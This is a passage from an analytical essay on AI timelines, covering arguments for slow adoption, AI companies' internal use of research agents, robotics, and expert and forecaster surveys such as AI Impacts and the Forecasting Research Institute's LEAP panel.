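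The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that people and organizations cause the delay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they contrasted their view with the idea of AI as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Electricity changed the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, so AI could be both normal in their sense and transformative in Karnofsky's.

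Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, because better models do not change how long it takes to run a clinical trial, retrain a workforce or rewrite a law. Some people moved toward their position because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed some users. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warned these people that they might have misunderstood the position.

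Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a new research organization. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they still expect human and organizational change to determine how fast it transforms society. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They also mention that people resist self-driving cars despite evidence that these are safer than human drivers. They want to study and reduce such obstacles, and don't assume that today's delays are permanent.

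The best reply to the evidence of slow adoption is that AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for other organizations to reorganize. A hospital may need regulators' approval before it changes how it treats patients, but a software company can give its staff a new tool the same day. If automated research then produced much better AI, other organizations would be adopting something far more useful than the models available so far.

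Kapoor and colleagues' second argument would also apply inside AI companies. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as early evidence from two case studies.

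Other results are more favorable to AI. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference. In some situations, AI has predicted which research ideas would work better than human experts did. Two case studies and one workshop paper suggest that AI's ability to do good research on its own is well behind its ability to write code, but they are too little evidence to show whether that gap is widening.

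### How AI companies use their own models

AI companies should have the fewest obstacles to using AI. Their staff understand the technology and do much of their work on computers, and the companies have detailed data on how staff do that work. So where these companies still rely on people, the most likely reason is that the models aren't good enough.

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, without help. That was double the share in March, and the share for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Success depends heavily on the kind of work, as these estimates from OpenAI and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* show:

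| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The lowest figure is for programming, one of the areas where models do best on tests. Real engineering involves large, unfamiliar systems and unwritten standards, and agents often produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes.

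OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If researchers go from delegating equal numbers of each to four easy tasks for every hard one, the success rate rises from 40% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. The figures could also understate the improvement, since people tend to give a tool harder tasks as they come to trust it.

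OpenAI's researchers also seem to find the agents very useful. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. These are opinions, but they come from researchers who use the tools every day.

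How much work agents do is a poorer measure of how much AI contributes. In October, each OpenAI researcher ran 5.7 workdays of agent labor per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. If an agent's workday were worth a person's, the company's research staff would in effect have grown almost sevenfold. Progress does not appear to have sped up nearly that much. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic sped up only about twofold.

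People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers said people came up with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited the agent with key insights. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some researchers complained that agents lacked "research taste," but one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

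Agents also needed more supervision than the success rates might suggest. Fortune (2026) reported that in an earlier OpenAI study, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention.

Anthropic's figures show a similar pattern. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at more than 90% by November. Deciding what to build and checking that it works also take time, so this doesn't mean AI does 90% of the engineering.

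Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a broader measure, in which Anthropic places each piece of AI research and development on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. AI at least collaborated closely on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

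Anthropic built this index from Slack messages and other internal documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The index is also a prototype, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it published the figures. The exact figure of 26% is somewhat doubtful, but the method is unlikely to have created the appearance of such a large change in six months.

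Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research find that companies have handed over decisions to AI agents much more slowly than the work itself. People still choose the general direction and approve costly training runs and releases, so agents have to wait for them. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input. Without the waiting, an average session would finish in a fifth of the time, so the company has a strong incentive to let agents decide more. Leading companies expect to be able to hand over the whole process in 2027 or 2028.

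These data weaken the claim that AI is useful mainly on tests. They also suggest that slow adoption by organizations only partly explains AI's small effect on the economy, because even the companies most eager to use AI need people for judgment, planning and correction.

### Robots and physical work

Much work is physical, and definitions of AI milestones differ on whether AI must be able to do it. AGI doesn't require robots, but high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of every occupation do, since both need machines that can cook, nurse and repair pipes. PASTA involves physical experiments, but AI could direct human technicians to carry them out.

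Robots are still behind software. Erdil, a relatively skeptical forecaster, predicts that by next year AI will be able to control robots well enough to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. That would be fast progress, but building a house or running a chemistry laboratory is much harder than folding laundry.

Patel's explanation for slow progress in computer use, where AI operates ordinary websites and programs, also applies to robots. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result and a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. This is possible in programming, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practicing purchases on its site. Developers can build imitation websites, but this takes a lot of labor. Robots have the same problem in a real kitchen, and a simulated kitchen also has to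 get the physics right.

A more general argument for long delays in robotics is Moravec's paradox, which holds that what people find easy is hard for machines. Narayanan and Kapoor call it neither true nor useful. Even if they are right, factories would still have to build the robots after the software works. Suppose they made a million capable robots in 2027 and doubled their output every year. The total would reach a billion at the end of 2036. If output grew by 30% a year instead, it would take until 2048. Physical automation could therefore lag many years behind cognitive automation and still happen within the lifetimes of most people alive today.

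### When slow adoption matters

Slow adoption delays the effects of AI more than it delays AI itself, so it is only slight evidence against Karnofsky's dates but much stronger evidence against forecasts of rapid economic growth.

Low use does bear on ability in two ways. When willing users try AI for a job and go back to hiring people, as Patel did, they reveal a weakness that the tests missed. Low sales would also leave AI companies with less money for training and experiments, which would slow the development of better models.

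Otherwise, the answer depends on how soon AI can do nearly all cognitive work and how long it then takes to spread. If such AI arrived in 2040 and took 30 years to transform the economy, the transformation would come in 2070, four years before the average 30-year-old of today dies. If it arrived in 2050 and took just as long to spread, the average 30-year-old would live to see the technology but not the transformed economy, while the average newborn would see both.

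## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, starting in 2016. The survey asks AI researchers how soon machines will be able to do all human work, and tells them to disregard how long firms would then take to adopt the machines. The survey row in Karnofsky's 2021 table comes from the first round.

### How the survey works

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," so that people worried about AI's dangers would have no special reason to respond. It also paid respondents. About 17% of the people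 it contacted took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023, which is about normal for a large survey of specialists.

AI Impacts asks different random groups about two milestones:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines working without human help can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers."
- Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when "all occupations are fully automatable." An occupation counts as automatable once machines can do it without help, and do it "better and more cheaply than human workers."

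Both definitions exclude cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so either milestone could arrive while most people still had jobs.

Each respondent gives three pairs of dates and probabilities. Half of them estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The others estimate the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL.

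Three points don't make a complete forecast, so *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) fits a gamma curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. A gamma curve rises smoothly from zero on the date of the survey toward 100%, and two adjustable numbers set its shape. If three researchers give HLMI a 90%, 50% and 10% chance by 2050, the group's probability for 2050 is 50%, even though the three disagree widely. The published 50% date is the year the average curve crosses 50%.

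### Four rounds of dates

| Round | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Reports differ on the date that the 2022 survey forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave 37 years from 2022, or 2059, while Grace and colleagues later gave 2060.

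The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, while the FAOL date moved later by 28 years. In little more than a year after that, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the HLMI date moved earlier by 13 years and the FAOL date by 48. The larger pool of respondents does not explain the change, because people who had published at the two original conferences gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else.

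Grace and colleagues also asked about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, respondents moved their dates earlier by an average of only one year. That gives little reason to expect the final goal 13 years sooner, unless the steps after these tasks also seem easier than before. Respondents may have thought so, but part of the 13-year shift was probably a change of mood.

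AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It received 2,052 responses, or 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

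Respondents gave these answers two years ago, when METR had not yet measured a time horizon as long as one hour. Public models have since reached up to 27 hours. The 2042 date therefore reflects almost none of the recent progress in AI agents.

The sample probably also contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues, and this may make the forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They found academics more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, but 25 interviews are too few to show how large the difference is across the field.

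AI Impacts looked for other biases in the 2023 round. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate, but they made up about a tenth of the people invited. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI earlier than others, so a balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

### Every task or every occupation

Respondents have placed FAOL between 56 and 104 years after HLMI, a gap that is hard to justify. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon afterward.

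In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expect AI to surpass people at everything and then leave some jobs to them for generations, even while AI does the AI research. No single respondent has to believe this, since different people answered the two questions. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should hold similar views, and the difference in wording must account for nearly all of the gap between their answers.

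Grace and colleagues don't know why the wording matters so much. One difference is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, but this can't explain much of the gap. In the 2023 survey, the HLMI curve reached 50% in 2047, when the FAOL curve was at roughly 17%. Fear of disruption could account for that difference only if respondents saw about a two-thirds chance that some disaster would stop the research within 24 years.

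The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that they think will be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate may take "all occupations" literally, while someone asked about "every task" may think mainly of work on a computer.

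If that is what happened, the FAOL answers are better forecasts of the milestone as defined, and the HLMI answers are closer to a forecast of transformative AI, because AI could be transformative without mastering the last few occupations. But this is a guess about what respondents had in mind that the surveys did not test.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

Respondents also give much later dates when AI Impacts supplies the years and asks for probabilities than when it supplies the probabilities and asks for years. In 2023, people asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, in about 2057, while people asked for years put it 17 years away, in about 2040. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

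*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from the 2023 round, which show the same inconsistency without any fitted curves. Respondents who were asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 20 years. Those who were asked how likely it was within a given number of years gave median answers of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years.

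So the form of the question changed the date by 17 years, more than the 13 years it moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Because AI Impacts uses both forms every time, the trend between rounds is more reliable than any single date. Even the people who gave the later dates in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than the whole sample had in 2022.

Neither form is obviously better. Giving people a list of years may lead them to assume the answer lies within it, and asking for a 90% date may push them to name one even if they doubt the event will ever happen. A few people gave such distant 50% dates for FAOL that the mean was hundreds of thousands of years away, while the median was 70 years.

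### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski examined how the 2023 answers should be combined and concluded that the usual presentation is misleading about when researchers expect full automation. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. One gave both dates, and six presented only the earlier HLMI date as researchers' view, although the survey's questions about HLMI and FAOL were nearly identical.

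He therefore pooled the answers to both questions, weighting each question equally. He also used curves that pass through all three of a person's points, which a gamma curve often can't do. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. Such errors made little difference to the combined forecast.

He also used the median of people's probabilities for each year instead of the mean. Suppose five researchers give HLMI a 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% chance by some early date. The mean is about 32%, because the two high answers pull it up, but the median is only 5%. If they give 10%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100% for a much later date, the mean is about 75% and the median is 95%. The median therefore produces a curve that starts lower and rises more steeply.

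Some statisticians recommend combining forecasts with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one of two forecasters changed an answer from 1% to 0.1%, this method would reduce the combined estimate sharply, while the ordinary mean would hardly change. Adamczewski could not use it because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result for the whole group.

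These are the results for 2023, with a straight line drawn between the published points to estimate the chances by 2076 and 2100:

| Curve | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date | By 2076 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | about 64% | about 75% |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | about 33% | about 45% |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | about 53% | about 77% |

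Adamczewski's calculation gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. The 80% date for FAOL is so late because a sizable minority of respondents gave it almost no chance for centuries. The average probability cannot reach 80% until theirs rises, however certain everyone else is.

He also wanted readers to see how much researchers disagree. In the pooled answers, a quarter of researchers gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. He would rather report that full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103 than give a single year.

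Pooling is the fairest summary for someone who can't tell which wording is better, and it prevents people from choosing the date they like. But 2073 is a compromise between two incompatible sets of answers, and few respondents may have had a date near it in mind. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that pooling was an improvement, and he had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean, even though that choice makes a large difference.

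He has not published a pooled date for the latest round. Since 2023, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved 5 years earlier and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) 18 years earlier. If the pooled date has moved earlier by between 5 and 18 years, it would now fall between 2055 and 2068.

### What the dates mean for a person with 50 years to live

An average 30-year-old American can expect to live about 50 more years, until 2076. This person would reach the following ages by the years in which the surveys give each milestone a 50% chance:

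| Round | Age at the HLMI date | Age at the FAOL date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 65 | 140 |
| 2022 | 64 | 168 |
| 2023 | 51 | 120 |
| 2024 | 46 | 102 |

The HLMI dates all fall within the person's expected lifetime and the FAOL dates all fall after it, so the researchers' answers support or contradict the claim about lifetimes depending on which question one cites. The person would be 77 at Adamczewski's pooled date of 2073, but a moderate change in the weights would move that date past 2076.

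A person could live to see an event even if its forecast date falls after their expected death. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability of FAOL within 50 years, which comes close to asking whether a 30-year-old will live to see it. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 25%. For HLMI within 40 years, the median was 50% and the mean was 55%.

Karnofsky noticed in 2021 that a minority of respondents gave much later dates. These respondents had answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL). He argued that forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should, if anything, be too late for PASTA, his term for AI that can automate scientific and technological advancement. But people who give inconsistent answers about tasks and occupations might also have been inconsistent about research.

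Respondents expected HLMI to speed up technological progress dramatically, but not necessarily at once. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that this would happen within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance that it would happen within 30 years. If HLMI arrived in 2042, those 30 years would end in 2072, when a person with 50 years left to live should still be alive.

### Other surveys

Earlier surveys gave similar dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The latest HLMI date of 2042 is hardly earlier than the dates some experts gave twelve years before, although the surveys worded the question differently and asked different people.

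Skeptics often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence against the simplest forecasts based on computing power, which assume that scaling up will be enough. It is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because a researcher who expects the necessary new methods in 2030 could give the same answer as one who expects them in 2130. What counts as "current methods" also changes, since developers have kept changing how they train models.

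A smaller survey shows that people can think a breakthrough is necessary and still expect AGI soon. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, gives these answers:

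| When AGI will arrive | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Never | 3.9% |

Two thirds of the respondents thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, but 52.4% said that reaching it required a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the respondents must have held both views.

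Cybernews's definition is much easier to meet than HLMI because it does not require AI to do every task, cost less than a person or control robots. Cybernews also surveyed only 103 people. Even if it had chosen them at random, the margin of error on the two-thirds figure would be about nine percentage points either way. The survey included people who had only contributed to papers or published without peer review, so its respondents may differ from those AI Impacts surveys. The results suggest that many researchers now expect very capable AI soon, but they can't show how far opinion has moved since the last AI Impacts survey.

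### Whether AI researchers are good at forecasting AI

AI researchers know which methods are promising and where current systems fail. But forecasting when machines will do every job also requires them to judge how investment, chip production, robotics and government policy will develop, and to turn those judgments into calibrated probabilities. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting," and that specialists in other fields have often forecast poorly.

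In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, and the whole survey takes about 15 minutes. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have determined the results, but most of the dates are quick guesses by people who usually think about other problems.

Averaging many guesses can give a good estimate when their errors point in different directions, but it does not remove an error that most people share. The framing effects are shared errors, since the two groups' averages differed by decades even though each group contained hundreds of people. Adding more respondents would make each average more precise but would not bring the two closer together.

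Asking researchers about their own areas uses their knowledge more directly. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents how far their area had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending each answer at a constant pace gave a median of 19 more years to human-level performance, or about 2042. That is close to the HLMI forecast from the same survey and more than 70 years earlier than the FAOL forecast. The median describes a typical area, and the slowest areas would take longer. However, the calculation assumes that progress does not accelerate, and 60% of respondents said it had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, while only 17% said it had been slower.

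AI researchers have made some large mistakes in forecasting their own field. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, but AI models have already solved many such problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, though they did better than superforecasters.

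Professional caution may be one reason. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), academic researchers became wary of predictions after the "AI winters," when AI had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. A researcher who remembers those periods may prefer a distant date to one that could look foolish in ten years.

Academics are still somewhat more cautious than others, but few will now name a specific task they are sure AI won't be able to do soon. Some say AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, but they don't seem to have changed how they live.

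## Forecasting panels and individual forecasters

AI Impacts draws a new sample of researchers for each round of its survey, so its averages can shift even if no one has changed their mind. A standing panel avoids this problem by questioning the same people each time. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, repeated questioning may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence.

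The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists answer new questions about once a month and explain their reasoning. Many of the questions can be settled within a few years, so the institute can score each person's accuracy.

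The experts disagree a great deal, but their professions explain very little of the disagreement. In the first three waves, the institute compared the four kinds of expert 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of the comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

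### The panel's dates for AGI

The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it does. AGI here means a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people did these tasks in 2025.
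- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To get the overall chance by each date, multiply by 80%:

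| Date | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The institute's headline gives 2050 without stating the condition, so a reader could easily think it means an even chance by that year. A straight line between the rows for 2050 and 2065 puts the overall median date at about 2057. This is approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly the answer a typical expert would.

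Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 if it does happen, so their overall chance is 40% by then. In 2025 they had tended to expect slightly less progress than the experts.

The institute does not appear to have published newer AGI dates from the panel. A new wave might well give earlier dates, because before the survey closed, a new model's result on METR's time-horizon test was already close to what the experts had forecast for the end of 2026.

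### Forecasting what the panel will say

The institute often asks what the panel will agree on so it can score the answers by counting votes, since people may still disagree in 2030 about how capable AI has become. This format led to a dispute over one of the panel's first questions, which described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would then choose each description as the best match.

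The average expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted that the rapid scenario would get 23% of the votes and the slow one 28%. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities that experts gave to the scenarios. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

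Bouchard gave the example of a volcanologist who thinks a volcano has a 30% chance of erupting by 2050. Suppose you ask the volcanologist what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that it has erupted. The true figure will be close to either 0% or 100%. The volcanologist could answer 0%, the more likely outcome, or 30%, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

The best answer depends on the scoring rule. The institute penalizes the square of the error, which rewards panelists for giving the probability-weighted average of the possible results. That average can differ from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a panelist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress and expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The best answer is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. If the rule penalized the absolute error instead, the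 best answer would be 10%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question as a request for the probability.

Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, defended the format as a way to reward accuracy on a question that nobody could otherwise score. But the institute changed its report and public summary to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction is right, so the 23% is only a rough guide to how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

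Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, which might lead people to treat considerable progress as the minimum. Murphy replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The AGI question in the eighth wave is better because it asks for the probability of one definite event, a majority vote. That probability still differs a little from the probability of AGI. For example, a panelist who gives AGI an 85% chance, and thinks a majority would say it exists 90% of the time if it does and 5% of the time if it doesn't, should answer 77%. Nobody is likely to hold the vote in 2050, since the institute plans to run the panel only through 2028. In practice, the panelists are forecasting when informed people would agree that AGI has arrived, which could be some years after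 it does.

### Expected impact by 2040

LEAP has also asked directly how much AI will change the world. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. These are the average probabilities that panelists gave in spring 2026 for AI's level in 2040:

| Level | Description | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
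| 8 | Technology of the century, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch, such as the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The Forecasting Research Institute places the industrial revolution at level 9, so the top two levels together are close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Experts gave those two levels a 35% chance by 2040, up from 32% in 2025. A straight line between Karnofsky's 2021 figures for 2036 and 2060 gives about 17% by 2040.

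The experts' 35% is also well above the roughly 22% chance of AGI by 2040 that their dates imply. Some experts may think AI can transform society without outperforming excellent professionals in every office occupation. Part of the difference may arise because the 35% is a mean and the AGI figures are medians.

The institute can track changes in individual opinions because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the impact question both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' most common first choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century." Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

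### Groups chosen in other ways

In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave much earlier dates. Their median answer for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing was 2033. Half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045. They gave AGI a 25% chance of existing by 2030.

In that survey, AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, and do them better and more cheaply than human workers. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only work done on computers.

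Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has long-running questions on the same subject. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked its users when a single AI system will pass four tests, which Longterm Wiki summarizes:

- It passes a hard Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person. Manifold, a betting site that copied the question, gives the length as two hours and says the exchange can include images and audio.
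- It can assemble a complicated model car, or do something equivalent.
- It scores at least 75% on every subject in a standard set of academic exams, and 90% on average.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt.

In mid-2026 the median date on Metaculus was November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. In October 2025 the median had been June 2033, with a 75% chance by June 2045. In less than a year, the median moved about two and a half years earlier and the 75% date moved almost nine years earlier.

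AI could pass these tests without transforming the economy, because they don't require it to be affordable or able to do whole jobs. On a related question with only 35 forecasters, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, far below explosive growth.

Metaculus users also gave a median of September 2027 for a weaker form of general AI, and a median of 28 months from then to superintelligence. Adding the two suggests superintelligence around January 2030, ten months before the median date for ordinary general AI. Different people answered each question, and medians can't strictly be added, but the inconsistency is a reason not to treat these dates as accurate to the nearest year.

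Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, defined AGI by another kind of Turing test. In late 2022 the group gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042 and a 73% chance by 2100, and Samotsvety (2023) raised both figures somewhat. A reader fitted a curve to the members' new answers and got 30% by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 79% by 2100, with a median of 2042, which was close to the group's own summary.

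The curve fitted to Samotsvety's forecast gave a 20% chance of AGI by the start of 2027. If no system has passed the group's test by then, and nothing else has changed, the median date becomes about 2054. The group would presumably have moved its dates earlier again because of the progress since 2023, but it does not seem to have published a newer forecast. Another reader of the forecast doubted that the test was a good target, because judges might still be able to spot an AI by small differences long after AI had transformed the economy, and an AI that fooled them might be too expensive to replace workers.

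Heads of AI companies have given the earliest dates, though rarely with probabilities or exact definitions. In January 2025, Dario Amodei expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That month, Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive before Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away.

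FutureSearch instead tracks individual researchers who give specific dates and revise them. It defines AGI as the point when AI can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than humans, though it concedes that this definition is a stretch for some of these researchers. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier, including Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project.

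A forecaster who expects to move their date earlier next month should do so today, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. The shifts in the tracker don't prove that these forecasters broke this rule, because surprising news can move everyone's dates the same way. But ten forecasters who move their dates earlier after the same model release are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because they are reacting to the same news.

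### How selection affects the dates

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on AI safety. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI within ten years, and that 10% of them go into safety work, compared with 1% of the others. The safety field then has 20 people who expect AGI soon and 8 who don't. In a survey of the field, 71% would say they expect AGI within ten years, although only 20% of the original 1,000 researchers do.

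The summit's organizers also chose whom to invite. One attendee complained that they had favored people with a particular outlook, and guessed that it represents about 30% of the thinking in the field. An organizer accepted that an event about the risk of human extinction would attract such people, but thought the respondents still held a wide range of views. Their range of views on timelines was narrow, since nobody's median was later than 2045.

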